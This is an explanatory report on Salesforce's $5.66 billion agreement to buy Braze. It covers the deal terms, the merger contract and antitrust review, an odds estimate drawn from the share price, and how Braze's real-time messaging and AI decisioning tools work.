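# Salesforce's agreement to buy Braze for $5.66 billion

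## The two companies and the deal announced in October 2026

On 20 October 2026 the American software company Salesforce agreed to buy Braze, a New York company whose software businesses use to send personalised messages to their customers. Salesforce will pay $47.50 in cash for each Braze share, 58% more than the last price before the announcement. The deal's enterprise value is about $5.66 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Salesforce to acquire Braze for $5.66B enterprise value, $47.50 cash per share* (2026), an automated summary of the report that Salesforce filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that morning. Salesforce expects to complete the purchase in its fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 February 2027, if Braze's shareholders and the regulators approve.

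By early December 2026 Salesforce had signed the deal but not completed it. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, covered the results Salesforce published on 2 December and listed Braze among its announced purchases, while the purchase of Fin, a customer service company, had already closed. A shareholder vote on the Braze deal still looked some way off. Earnings Feed's *Braze, Inc*, which tracks the company's SEC filings, listed no merger proxy statement (the document that asks shareholders to vote on a merger) among the ten most recent filings as of 19 November. Braze's shares closed that day at $46.24, which was $1.26 below the deal price, so investors evidently thought the deal was likely but not certain to close.

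### Salesforce and its marketing products

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software and trades on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker CRM. The software's core is a shared record of each customer. Before phoning a buyer, a salesperson can look up past orders, colleagues' promises and open complaints, and afterward can add a note for whoever phones next. Marc Benioff, now chair and chief executive, founded the company with three partners in San Francisco in 1999. It was among the first to sell business software as a subscription over the internet, when most companies installed programs on their own machines.

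Salesforce still gets nearly all its revenue from subscriptions and support. According to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), they brought in $11.1 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue in the three months to 31 October 2026. Salesforce expects revenue of between $46.25 billion and $46.4 billion for the full financial year. Clients buy many of these subscriptions by the "seat", meaning a licence for one employee. Wheatley reports that Benioff told analysts in December that the seats were "durable".

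The product closest to Braze's is Marketing Cloud, Salesforce's own marketing software, so Salesforce is buying a competitor. Deutscher (2026), in *Salesforce to acquire marketing automation provider Braze for $5.66B*, writes that both products combine customer data from different sources to personalise marketing campaigns, and that both have AI features that automate part of the work. MediaPost's *Braze Buy To Transform Salesforce, Enable Instant Behavior Triggers* (2026) identifies speed as the difference between them, since Salesforce designed Marketing Cloud around campaigns measured in hours and days.

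Salesforce intends to make Braze part of Marketing Cloud and to use it alongside Data 360 and Agentforce. Data 360, formerly Data Cloud, combines a company's records on each customer, such as online orders and help desk calls, from different systems. Agentforce is a product line for building and running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling refund requests with little or no human help.

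Braze is one of several recent purchases by Salesforce. Informatica, a data management company it had already acquired, contributed $470 million to revenue in the latest quarter. In June 2026, Salesforce announced that it would pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone (Salesforce, 2026). In November, two weeks after announcing the $5.66 billion Braze deal, it agreed to buy Cresta, which also automates customer service, for $2.7 billion.

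### Braze and what it sells

Bill Magnuson, the chief executive, and his co-founders started Braze in New York in 2011 under the name Appboy. At first it served mobile app makers. It changed its name to Braze in 2017, after expanding well beyond apps, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2021.

Braze is much smaller than Salesforce. Its revenue from May to July 2026 was $227.2 million, while Salesforce (2026) reported $11.3 billion for the same three months, about fifty times as much. But Braze is growing faster. Its revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, while Salesforce's rose 13%, and Salesforce forecasts growth of 8% to 10% for the current quarter. Braze also brings in a little more cash than it spends. Braze (2026) reported free cash flow of $21.7 million for the May to July quarter, up from $3.5 million a year earlier.

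Braze sells a customer engagement platform, which is software that collects data on what a company's customers do and uses it to send them messages by app, email, text or web. Deutscher gives the example of an electronics retailer that puts everyone who has bought a smartphone through its website into one group. Suppose a woman buys a phone there on Monday. The platform records the sale, adds her to the group, and on Thursday emails her an offer for a case that fits her model. If she ignores it, the same offer appears when she next opens the retailer's app. The reminders stop once she buys the case. The retailer's marketing staff decide in advance who belongs in the group and how often one shopper may see an offer, and the platform tracks the purchases and sends the messages, for millions of shoppers at a time if needed.

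The retailer pays for this, not the shopper, who will probably never hear of Braze. Braze has about 2,770 customers, including the design software company Canva, the grocery delivery service Instacart, the payment app Venmo, Dairy Queen, Equinox and Urban Outfitters. All of these companies serve large numbers of individual people and want them to come back. If Braze's revenue for the May to July quarter held steady for a year, it would come to about $909 million, or roughly $330,000 per customer. Big accounts presumably pull that average up, but it still shows that Braze's typical client is a business with a sizeable marketing budget.

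### What the $5.66 billion measures

Press reports differ on what the headline figure means. Deutscher writes that Salesforce plans to acquire Braze for $5.66 billion in cash, and iTnews' *Salesforce snaps up Braze* simply calls it a US$5.66 billion deal. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Agrees to Buy Braze at About $5.66 Billion Enterprise Value* (2026) matches the summary of Salesforce's own filing, and this is the correct reading. Enterprise value is the price of all a company's shares, plus its debt, minus its cash:

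enterprise value = (price per share × number of shares) + debt − cash

Enterprise value subtracts cash because the buyer gets it along with the company. If you pay $500,000 for all the shares in a corner shop that has $60,000 in the bank and no debt, the shop itself costs you $440,000. Debt is added because the buyer takes it on. If the shop also owed $100,000, the true cost would be $540,000. Investors tend to use enterprise value when they argue over whether a price is fair, because it lets them compare companies with very different amounts of cash and debt.

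For Braze, the calculation needs a share count and a cash balance. In its results release, Braze reported $413.9 million in cash, restricted cash and marketable securities on 31 July 2026. The share count is harder to find. Braze calculated earnings per share in the same release using 114.2 million "diluted" shares, which include some of the shares that employees have yet to receive under their pay agreements. At $47.50 each, those shares are worth $5.42 billion. Subtracting the cash leaves $5.01 billion, about $650 million less than the announced value.

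Working backwards closes the gap. Add the cash to $5.66 billion, divide by $47.50, and the answer is about 127.9 million shares.

| | With the diluted count in Braze's results | With the count that $5.66 billion implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 114.2 million | 127.9 million |
| Value of the shares at $47.50 | $5.42 billion | $6.07 billion |
| Minus cash and securities | $0.41 billion | $0.41 billion |
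| Enterprise value | $5.01 billion | $5.66 billion |

The extra 13.7 million shares most likely come from employee stock awards. Braze pays its staff partly in restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays for a set time, and partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The accounting rules for diluted earnings count only a portion of the awards that employees have not yet earned, but a buyer has to account for all of them. According to secwatch.observer's *Salesforce to acquire Braze for $47.50 per share in cash* (2026), a summary of Braze's SEC filing, employees get cash for stock units that have vested, or been earned, and for options with a fixed price below $47.50. Option holders would normally receive the difference between the two prices. Unvested stock units turn into Salesforce stock units, which employees must still stay on to earn.

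This is an estimate that assumes Braze has no debt. Each $47.5 million of debt in Salesforce's own calculation would lower the implied share count by one million. The estimate also uses a cash balance from July, which will have changed by the time the deal closes.

Even so, the estimate is good enough to show that $5.66 billion is not the sum shareholders will receive. All of Braze's shares and awards are worth about $6.1 billion at the offer price. Salesforce will pay less than that in cash at closing, because unvested awards will become Salesforce stock units. If 114.2 million is a fair guide to the number of shares and awards that qualify for cash, the payout will be around $5.4 billion, and Salesforce will also get Braze's own $0.4 billion. Individual investors will receive $47.50 a share regardless of which total is reported.

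### When fiscal 2028 falls

Salesforce's financial year runs from 1 February to 31 January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. The quarter that ended on 31 October 2026 was therefore the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Salesforce expects the deal to close in fiscal 2028, which runs from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028. That forecast allows for a closing as early as February 2027, a little over three months after the announcement, or as late as January 2028.

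Braze's financial year also ends on 31 January, so the two companies' quarterly results cover the same months and are easy to compare. Salesforce did not expect the deal to affect its guidance for fiscal 2027, which ends before the earliest expected closing date. When it announced the deal, it had given no guidance for fiscal 2028, the year in which Braze's revenue should first count towards its own.

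### The questions in dispute

The most obvious point of dispute is the price. Salesforce offered $47.50 a share for Braze, whose stock stood at $30.04 the day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Braze Shares Close at $45.57, Below Salesforce's $47.50 Offer* (2026). It is unclear whether Salesforce is overpaying or the market had undervalued a growing company. It is also unclear whether Salesforce can absorb Braze, since it will own two products that do much the same job, and many of Braze's customers could have bought Marketing Cloud and chose not to. Both questions are complicated by disagreement about how AI affects the value of marketing software. If an AI agent can write a campaign, pick the audience and send the messages, companies may have less reason to pay for a platform like Braze's, or they may need one more than before, because the agent still needs a source of customer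 data and a way to send messages.

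## The merger contract and the steps to closing

The deal can close only if shareholders and regulators allow it. Wachtell Lipton and Covington advised Salesforce, and Davis Polk represented Braze, according to Law360's *Wachtell Lipton, Covington Aid Salesforce's $5.66B Braze Buy*. The contract terms described here come from automated summaries on secwatch.observer, whose publisher advises readers to check them against the original filings.

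### What happens to Braze and its shares

Salesforce is buying Braze through a subsidiary called Banff Acquisition Sub. At closing, Banff will merge into Braze and cease to exist, and Salesforce will own Braze. Braze shareholders will receive $47.50 in cash for each Class A share.

Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger, and buyers like it because the acquired company stays the same legal entity. Braze's contract with Instacart, for instance, would still be with Braze, so Salesforce would not normally need Instacart's consent unless the contract has a clause about changes of ownership.

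A merger also binds every shareholder, so if the vote passes, those who voted against it still lose their shares and get $47.50 for each. Because Braze is a Delaware company, their only alternative is to ask a court to appraise the shares under Delaware law and accept its figure, which may be lower than the deal price.

The contract refers to Class A shares because Braze used to have Class B shares as well, which carried ten votes each instead of one. Braze's charter required the Class B shares to convert once they made up less than 10% of all shares, which first happened on 21 October 2025. Boardroom Alpha's *Braze Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which reproduces the company's filing, shows that every Class B share became one Class A share on 30 January 2026, leaving about 112.7 million Class A shares and no Class B shares.

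The conversion may have greatly changed who decides on the merger, though it did not change what anyone will be paid. Each Class B share carried ten votes and every other share carried one, so if ten of every 100 shares were Class B, those ten would have outvoted the other 90 by 100 votes to 90. If Salesforce had made its offer a year earlier, holders of slightly under a tenth of the company could still have outvoted everyone else.

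Braze employees' unvested stock units, including performance stock units, which normally pay out only if the company meets set targets, will convert into Salesforce units. Contracts like this usually convert awards at equal value. For example, if Salesforce shares trade at $190, a Braze engineer with 1,000 unvested units, worth $47,500 at the deal price, would get 250 Salesforce units. Their value would then move with Salesforce's share price, while ordinary Braze shareholders would have a fixed sum in cash. Before closing, Braze will also end its employee stock purchase plan, which typically lets staff buy shares at a discount through their pay.

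### The shareholder vote

The merger needs a majority vote of Braze's Class A holders. Delaware law measures that majority against all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Based on the 112.7 million shares outstanding in January, approval would require just over 56.3 million votes. That number will change slightly by the time of the vote because Braze keeps issuing shares to staff.

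Certain Braze shareholders have already signed a voting and support agreement, committing them to vote for the merger and against any competing proposal. Buyers ask for these agreements because they make approval more likely and discourage rival bids. The effect on the vote depends on how many shares the signers own. If they held 10% of Braze, Salesforce would need about 45.1 million more votes from the other 101.4 million shares, or 44% of them. If they held 30%, it would need only 29% of the remaining shares.

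Before the vote, Braze must send shareholders a proxy statement, and Delaware law requires at least 20 days' notice of the meeting. A proxy statement normally describes the negotiations, including any other bidders, and gives the board's reasons for accepting. It also usually includes management's financial forecasts and a bank's opinion on whether the price is fair, so it should provide much more evidence for the argument over $47.50. Shareholders routinely sue over American mergers, claiming that the proxy statement left something out. Companies often respond by publishing more detail, and the suits rarely stop a deal.

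### Antitrust and foreign-investment approval

The U.S. Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a deal of this size to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days for a merger. During that time, agency staff read the companies' documents and may call customers and competitors. If neither agency acts, the companies may close once the waiting period ends and they have met the other conditions, though an agency can still sue afterwards.

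If the agency needs more than 30 days, the buyer can withdraw its notice and file again, which gives the agency another 30 days. If staff have serious doubts, they issue a "second request", a demand for a large volume of internal documents and data. The waiting period then lasts until 30 days after both companies have complied. For example, if the agency sends a second request at the end of the first month and the companies take five months to answer it, the wait would last seven months. An agency that still objects has to go to court to stop the merger.

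The contract also requires other antitrust and foreign-investment approvals. Both companies are American, so the foreign-investment reviews are presumably in other countries, where Salesforce would be a foreign buyer. Governments mainly look for national security risks in these reviews, such as foreign control of sensitive personal data.

The obvious antitrust concern is that Braze competes with Salesforce's Marketing Cloud. A restaurant chain choosing between the two can now take Braze's quote to Salesforce and ask for a better one. After the merger, both quotes would come from the same company. Salesforce has lost Marketing Cloud customers to Braze in the past, and it would have less reason to improve the product once it owned Braze. Those losses make Braze a more attractive purchase, but they also make it easier for an antitrust agency to show that the two compete closely.

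The American antitrust agencies could also look at Salesforce's other purchases, because their 2023 merger guidelines allow them to examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. Salesforce's *mergers and acquisitions* page lists four agreements between February and June 2026, for Momentum, Contentful, m3ter and Fin. Braze and Cresta bring the year's total to at least six.

The counterargument is that many competitors remain. Adobe sells marketing software to large companies, Klaviyo is strong among online shops, and HubSpot mainly serves small and mid-sized businesses. Smaller specialists such as Iterable and MoEngage also compete. The restaurant chain could still use other companies' quotes when negotiating with Salesforce.

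How good that reply is depends on which products count as one market. The 2023 guidelines use a measure of concentration called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. When companies with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if the combined company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The shares in the following two examples are invented. In a broad market for all marketing software, Salesforce might have 10% and Braze 4%. Their combined share would be 14% and the index would rise by 80, so the presumption would not apply. In a narrow market for software that sends app, email and text messages for large consumer brands, they might have 20% and 12%. Their combined share would be 32% and the index would rise by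 480, so the presumption would apply and the companies would have to explain why the merger was harmless.

An agency that wanted to block the deal would therefore argue for the narrow market, in which HubSpot, for example, may not be a significant competitor, while Salesforce would argue for the broad one. A successful challenge looks unlikely even in a fairly narrow market, because enough suppliers would remain. But Salesforce and Braze compete directly, so a second request is quite possible. It would delay closing by months but would not necessarily stop the deal.

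### What each side pays if the deal fails

Braze must pay Salesforce $191.39 million if it accepts a better offer or if its board withdraws its support for the merger. Such fees are common, and Houlihan Lokey's *2024 transaction termination fee study* describes them as compensation for a buyer whose deal falls through, often because someone else outbid it. Salesforce has spent money on lawyers and bankers, and its offer has shown other possible buyers what Braze might be worth.

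The fee also makes a rival bid more expensive, because a rival that bought Braze would in effect bear it. It comes to about $1.70 for each of the 112.7 million shares, so a bid of $48 a share would cost the rival about $49.70, although shareholders would get only 50 cents more than Salesforce is offering. At 3.4% of the deal's enterprise value, the fee is large enough to deter a bidder who wants to pay slightly more than Salesforce but too small to stop one who thinks Braze is worth $55 a share.

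If shareholders vote the deal down, neither of the two fee triggers in secwatch.observer's summary would apply. Houlihan Lokey notes that some contracts require a fee after a failed vote, but only if a competing proposal had already appeared and the company then agrees to or completes a deal within a set period, typically six to 12 months. That rule keeps a board from avoiding the fee by letting the first deal lapse and signing with the rival soon after.

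Salesforce has to pay Braze $300 million if regulators permanently block the merger. That is between two and three days of Salesforce's revenue, and more than three years of Braze's free cash flow at the rate of its May to July quarter. Braze would need the money because a long review can damage a company, as staff leave and customers put off signing contracts until they know who will own the product.

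The fee would help shareholders much less. If the shares fell from $47.50 to their old price of $30.04, shareholders would lose nearly $2 billion across 112.7 million shares. The fee equals about 15% of that loss, and it would go to Braze, not to them.

The summary mentions only a permanent block as a reason Salesforce would have to pay. Many merger contracts also make the buyer pay if the deadline passes while regulators are still deciding. The full contract is worth checking for such a term, because companies often abandon a merger during a long review, before any court has ruled.

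### The deadline

Either side may abandon the merger if it has not closed by the outside date, 19 October 2027. The contract allows two 90-day extensions. Contracts usually reserve such extensions for cases where regulatory approval is the main condition still unmet.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2026 | Announcement of the deal |
| 1 February 2027 | Start of fiscal 2028, when Salesforce expects to close |
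| 19 October 2027 | Outside date |
| 17 January 2028 | Outside date after one extension |
| 31 January 2028 | End of fiscal 2028 |
| 16 April 2028 | Outside date after two extensions |

So the contract could keep the two companies bound for 11 weeks after the end of the year in which Salesforce expects to complete the deal. The outside date is later than the forecast because it has to leave room for a second request and perhaps a court case.

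Salesforce completed its last big software purchase, Informatica, in much less time than the Braze contract allows. It announced that agreement on 27 May 2025 and completed the purchase on 18 November, 175 days later (Salesforce, 2025). At the same pace, the Braze deal would close in mid-April 2027. The purchase of Fin also took less than six months. But Informatica's main business was data management and Fin's was customer service, so neither purchase raised quite the same competition question as buying a direct rival to Marketing Cloud.

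### Reading the odds from the share price

Braze's share price suggests that investors think the deal is very likely to close. The shares closed at $45.57 on the day of the announcement, up from $30.04 the day before, EconoTimes reported. Someone who bought at $45.57 would gain $1.93 if the deal closed, but would lose $15.53, about eight times as much, if it failed and the shares fell back to $30.04.

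To put a number on it, let *p* be the chance of closing and suppose that the share price is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

45.57 = p × 47.50 + (1 − p) × 30.04

Solving for *p* gives

p = (45.57 − 30.04) ÷ (47.50 − 30.04) = 15.53 ÷ 17.46 = 0.89

That is an 89% chance of closing, or about one chance in nine of failure.

However, this calculation treats $47.50 next year as if it were worth $47.50 today. An investor who could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only $45.67 today for a certain $47.50 in a year. Using $45.67 in the formula instead of $47.50 raises the chance of closing to 15.53 ÷ 15.63, or about 99%, so nearly all of the apparent doubt came from ignoring the wait for payment.

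Braze's share price if the deal fails is also a guess. It might fall below $30.04 if customers had left during the wait, or stay above that if the business had grown or Braze had just received $300 million, about $2.66 a share before tax. The table shows the implied chance of closing under different assumptions, using the $45.57 price and a 4% interest rate.

| Share price if the deal fails | Ignoring the wait | Closing in six months | Closing in a year |
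|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| $30.04 | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| $35.00 | 85% | 91% | 99% |

The same closing share price is therefore consistent with a probability of completion anywhere from 85% to 99%. An investor who expects the deal to close quickly should infer more doubt about its completion than one who expects a long wait, because a short wait accounts for less of the gap between the share price and the offer price.

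By 19 November the shares had risen to $46.24, according to Earnings Feed. Assuming a one-year wait from then, the formula gives a 104% chance that the deal closes, which is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Investors may have expected the deal to close sooner or accepted a return below 4%, or some may have hoped for a higher bid. An earlier expected closing is the simplest explanation. If investors wanted 4% a year and had no doubt that the deal would close, $46.24 would be the right price for a closing in late July 2027. If they had any doubt, they must have expected it to close even sooner. If they expected it to close in mid-April, which would match Informatica's pace, the price would imply about a 97% chance of closing.

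Earnings Feed also reports that five Braze insiders sold about $5 million of shares on 17 and 18 November instead of waiting for the $47.50 a share due at closing. The sales are weak evidence that the insiders doubted the deal, because they came to roughly 0.1% of Braze's shares, and executives often sell some stock on a fixed schedule or to pay the tax due when their awards vest.

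## The case for the deal: real-time messaging

Salesforce's main stated reason for buying Braze is speed. Many consumer brands want to respond to a customer's actions within seconds, but Salesforce designed Marketing Cloud for slower campaigns. Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, said Braze can turn customer behaviour into "personalized engagement at scale", according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce’s $5.66 Billion Braze Deal Would Add Marketing Technology* (2026).

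The argument is strongest for messages that lose their value quickly. Say a man opens a sandwich chain's app at 12:10, looks at the menu and closes it. A coupon at 12:15 might still persuade him to order lunch, but an email at nine the next morning would be too late. The software has even less time to choose a message inside the app, because it has to do so while he is still looking at the menu. A chain with five million app users has far too many of these moments every day for its staff to handle one at a time.

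Robin Washington, Salesforce's chief operating and financial officer, told analysts on 20 October that Braze would strengthen real-time, personalised mobile messaging for consumer brands with very large volumes. Salesforce made its name with a different kind of customer, companies whose salespeople may spend months on one contract. Washington also said Braze would bring engineers and salespeople, according to 李's *Salesforce 57亿美元买下Braze*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's report.

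### How Braze turns an event into a message

A retailer's developers build Braze's software kit into the retailer's app and website. The kit then sends Braze a short record, called an event, each time a shopper takes an action the retailer has chosen to track. An event might show that a particular shopper added size 6 trainers to a basket at 7:40 p.m. Other data, such as purchases in physical shops, comes from the retailer's own servers and databases. Deutscher counts more than 190 ready-made connectors for importing this data, and the retailer's staff write scripts to put it into a standard format.

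Each event updates the shopper's profile, Braze's record of that person. Of the customers that spend at least $500,000 a year with Braze, 96% use the software kit and 57% exchange data with Braze through a cloud data warehouse, a central database for analysis. Bill Magnuson gave investors these figures on 8 September (LSEG StreetEvents, *Q2 2027 Braze Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

The profile determines which segments the shopper belongs to. A segment is a group defined by a rule, such as "has something in the basket and has not ordered today". People usually enter and leave it instantly as their profiles change, according to *Segment Membership Calculation*, a training lesson for Braze users. For instance, a shopper leaves a "lapsed customers" segment once the profile records a new visit to the app.

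Canvas, Braze's journey builder, then determines the next step. A marketer uses it to draw a flow chart of messages, waits and forks, and each shopper moves through the chart separately. One kind of fork holds the shopper for a set period while Canvas checks for particular events. *Action Paths*, in Braze's documentation, explains that a shopper who places an order can move on as soon as Braze registers the order. But if the marketer has switched on "ranking", everyone waits until the period ends, and a shopper who did two things takes the higher-ranked path. If the period is one day, a shopper who would have received an immediate response gets it the next day.

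Braze sends the message by push notification, email, text or WhatsApp, or shows it in the app or on the website. If the shopper opens it, clicks or buys, Braze records a new event and updates the profile again. Braze also passes the results back to the retailer, and 87% of its large customers copy them into their own systems.

### One abandoned basket, handled two ways

Suppose a woman puts a $50 pair of trainers in the basket of a shop's app on Tuesday evening and closes the app at 7:46 without paying. The shop could use a Braze journey to remind her an hour later, or a scheduled batch campaign that lists all unpaid baskets at midnight and emails their owners at 9 a.m.

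| Time | Braze journey | Scheduled batch campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 7:46 p.m. | Her profile already shows the basket, and the one-hour wait begins | The basket sits in the shop's database |
| Tuesday, 8:46 p.m. | Braze finds no order and sends a push notification | Nothing happens |
| Midnight | Canvas is waiting to see whether she buys | The program adds her to the list |
| Wednesday, 9:00 a.m. | If she still has not bought, an email follows | She gets her first reminder |

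The first reminder arrives after one hour in the Braze journey and after more than 13 in the batch campaign. The one-hour delay is deliberate, because many shoppers come back without prompting and a reminder after ten seconds would irritate someone who had only gone to find a bank card.

Speed also helps the shop avoid sending the wrong message. Say the woman buys the trainers on the shop's website at seven on Wednesday morning. The order event takes her out of the Braze journey, so she gets no more messages from it. The batch list dates from midnight, so unless the program checks again, the shop emails her at nine about shoes she has already bought, possibly offering a 10% discount that she missed.

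Braze users can make the same mistake. According to *A common question we get from Braze users*, a post in the company's user forum, Braze by default checks whether a shopper is in the audience when it sends each message in a Canvas journey. In a simpler one-off campaign, it checks when the shopper enters, so the marketer has to switch on a second check if the campaign includes a delay.

Braze also cannot respond to an event it has not received. Sarthak Banta, a Braze specialist quoted by the email marketing agency Mavlers, warns that a company's other systems may send events in batches, perhaps three hours late. In the trainers example, an order placed at 8:00 p.m. would then reach Braze at 11:00, too late to stop the 8:46 reminder. A brand with slow data would get much less out of Braze than the sales pitch implies.

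### What Marketing Cloud could already do

Marketing Cloud does more than the midnight list suggests. Much of the product comes from ExactTarget, an email marketing company that Salesforce bought in 2013 and whose core business was scheduled mailings to large lists. But Marketing Cloud also has Journey Builder, its counterpart to Braze's Canvas, which can start a journey when the shop's own system sends it an event. A shop could use it to build the same one-hour reminder.

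Salesforce has added other real-time features. In 2020 it bought Evergage, whose software changes what a website shows while a visitor is still browsing. In 2024 it announced a faster layer for what is now Data 360, meant to update customer profiles in under a second.

Marketing Cloud can respond in real time, but a brand arguably has to do more work to make that happen. For the basket reminder, the shop's developers have to send both basket and order data to Marketing Cloud quickly, and loading orders from a nightly file is too slow. The brand may also need several Salesforce products that were first developed at different companies. In Braze, the profile, the journey and the message all use the same stream of events.

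Magnuson told investors that Braze believes its stream processor, the software that handles each event as it arrives, is the fastest in the industry and works at the highest scale. This is the seller's opinion, but a buyer could test it by feeding the same million events to both products and timing each message from tap to delivery. The buyer could also record how many weeks developers needed to set up each product, since the two probably differ more in setup time than in speed.

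### BrazeAI and the purchase of OfferFit

A person or a program still has to decide what a fast system sends. Braze's tools for this are called BrazeAI, and Magnuson described four of them in September.

| Tool | What it does | Magnuson's example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Builds and checks campaigns from a written request | Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, cut its campaign checks from six hours to seconds |
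| Agent Console | Lets marketers build AI agents that carry out one step of a journey | At a hackathon, an Australian food and drink company built an agent that reads survey answers, so a customer with cold coffee gets a message about cold coffee |
| Content Optimizer | Tests many combinations of subject line, text and button at once | Motorway, a British car-selling site, got more clicks and more car valuations |
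| Decisioning Studio | Chooses the message, time, channel and offer | None in detail |

Decisioning Studio grew out of OfferFit, a Boston company whose AI decisioning software learned by experiment which message, channel, time or offer worked best for each customer. Braze agreed in March 2025 to buy OfferFit for $325 million in cash and shares, and completed the purchase that June. OfferFit already worked alongside platforms like Braze's, and its customers included Canadian Tire, MetLife and Yelp. By March 2026, Braze (2026) had told investors that it had finished turning OfferFit into Decisioning Studio.

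Before AI decisioning, marketers mostly relied on A/B tests. They sent one version of a message to some customers and another to others, compared the results, and used the better version from then on. OfferFit replaced this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, records a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most reward.

In this invented example, which uses a much simpler rule than a commercial product would, a shop has three reminders for abandoned baskets. Reminder A is plain text, B offers 10% off, and C shows a photo with customer reviews. Their true order rates are 2%, 4% and 3%, but the software starts with no data on them. In the first round of 3,000 shoppers, it sends each reminder to 1,000. In each later round, it sends the reminder with the highest order rate so far to 80% of shoppers and each of the other two to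 10%.

| Round | Shoppers sent A / B / C | Orders from A / B / C | Order rate so far, A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 22 / 31 / 33 | 2.2% / 3.1% / 3.3% |
| 2 | 300 / 300 / 2,400 | 6 / 13 / 72 | 2.2% / 3.4% / 3.1% |
| 3 | 300 / 2,400 / 300 | 6 / 96 / 9 | 2.1% / 3.8% / 3.1% |

C comes out ahead in the first round by luck, so the software sends it to most shoppers in the second. But the software keeps sending the others to some shoppers, and by the end of that round B has overtaken C. From then on, most shoppers get the discount. If two more rounds go like the third, the shop gets 510 orders from 15,000 shoppers, compared with about 450 if it had split them equally throughout.

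Stopping an A/B test after the first round would have meant sending everyone C from then on, for a total of about 446 orders. A careful analyst would have kept testing, because 33 orders against 31 is practically a tie. The software keeps testing, so nobody has to decide when the evidence is good enough, but some shoppers go on getting weaker reminders. Sending B to everyone from the start would have brought about 600 orders.

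The choice of reward matters as much as the learning. Suppose the trainers cost the shop $35, so it makes $15 on a full-price sale and $10 on a discounted one. For every 1,000 shoppers, B brings 40 orders and $400 of profit, while C brings 30 orders and $450. The software will settle on B if it is rewarded for orders and on C if it is rewarded for profit. Magnuson says that Braze's customers choose the outcome, so a shop could choose orders and make less profit.

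The real task is also much bigger than picking one of three messages. Five messages, four channels, six sending times and three offers make 360 combinations. Testing each on 1,000 shoppers would take 360,000 people, and the best combination for a student may be wrong for the student's parents. The software therefore has to learn from similar customers and similar messages instead of testing every combination separately. This favours brands with millions of customers, which Washington said Salesforce wanted to serve better.

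### How good is the evidence of gains?

Braze's most specific result comes from Motorway, which used Content Optimizer to mix subject lines, body text and buttons in a single campaign. Magnuson reported 114% more clicks and 37% more car valuations, Motorway's main measure of success. Braze is the only source for these numbers. Magnuson did not say how many people received the campaign, how long the test ran or what Motorway compared the results with.

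If Motorway randomly chose some customers to get its old email during the same period, the new software probably caused the difference. If it instead compared the campaign with one from an earlier month, a busy season for used cars could explain part of the increase. Braze also chose which customer to write about, and it presumably chose one with better results than average.

Even if accurate, the 114% rise in clicks overstates the benefit. If both figures come from the same comparison, clicks rose to 2.14 times their old level and valuations to 1.37 times, so each click was about a third less likely to lead to a valuation, perhaps because catchier emails attracted people who were only curious. The 37% rise in valuations is the better measure, and it would still be a very good result if a proper experiment confirmed it.

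There is even less evidence for OfferFit. When Braze announced that it was buying OfferFit, it wrote that brands had seen "improved uplift" from the software, for instance in campaigns to win back inactive users, but it gave no figures. The Virgin Media O2 example concerns staff time, and faster checks don't necessarily lead to more phone contract sales.

Sales of the AI tools are better evidence that customers find them useful. About a third of Braze's large customers paid for at least one in the May to July quarter, up roughly nine percentage points from the quarter before. Companies with large budgets often check whether a tool works before they expand its use. More than 650 customers had also built an agent by September, though building one may be only a brief experiment.

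Motorway's result doesn't show the value of real-time messaging, because it came from choosing better words, which might have worked just as well in a scheduled email. To measure the value of speed, a shop could send one group of shoppers a basket reminder after an hour and a second group the same reminder the next morning. A third group should get no reminder, since some shoppers would have bought anyway. Braze's customers could easily run this experiment, and published results from several of them would be more useful to a buyer than another story like Motorway's.

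### The limits users can set

Brands are wary of letting AI write to their customers unsupervised. In September 2025, Braze asked a room of senior executives at Forge, its annual conference, who would let an AI system send content without review. Nobody raised a hand, according to Magnuson, who called this a gap in trust rather than technology.

Braze's response is a feature called Agentic Standards, which was still in public beta testing in September 2026. A marketing team enters its brand guidelines, content standards and legal rules once, and the software checks every campaign against them and passes or fails it. Operator can fix the problems the software finds, a log records each check, and the customer can still require a person to approve the campaign. Deutscher gives the example of a cap on how many times one shopper may see an ad.

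A cap like that is easy to enforce because the software only has to count, but rules that call for judgement are harder. A bank might ban any message that "could mislead a customer about fees", and an AI checker could pass an email that the bank's lawyers would have stopped. The bank would still want a person to approve such messages, which takes time. But it can approve a set of messages in advance and let the software choose among them within seconds, so human review need not delay each response.

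### The planned links with Data 360 and Agentforce

Salesforce's pitch goes beyond making Marketing Cloud faster. According to EconoTimes, Salesforce says Braze would complement its customer records and Data 360. 李 writes that Salesforce also plans to integrate Braze closely with Agentforce. The companies have not announced a combined product that customers can use, or a timetable for moving customers to one, according to Makhana Mornings' *Salesforce targets real-time marketing with $5.66bn Braze deal* (2026).

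Suppose the woman with the trainers complained to the shop's help desk about a late delivery. With such a product, Data 360 could combine this with her shopping history, and the Braze journey could hold back the reminder until someone had dealt with the complaint. Braze on its own is best at starting conversations, but an Agentforce agent could answer her if she replied to a WhatsApp reminder to ask whether the shoes run small.

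However, a shop may not need Salesforce to own Braze for this. Braze already takes in data from many outside systems, and a developer could send it the complaint as one more event. Common ownership should make the connection cheaper to set up and easier to maintain, with one company responsible when it breaks. That helps a shop that already uses Salesforce for its help desk, but does little for a Braze customer that uses none of Salesforce's other products.

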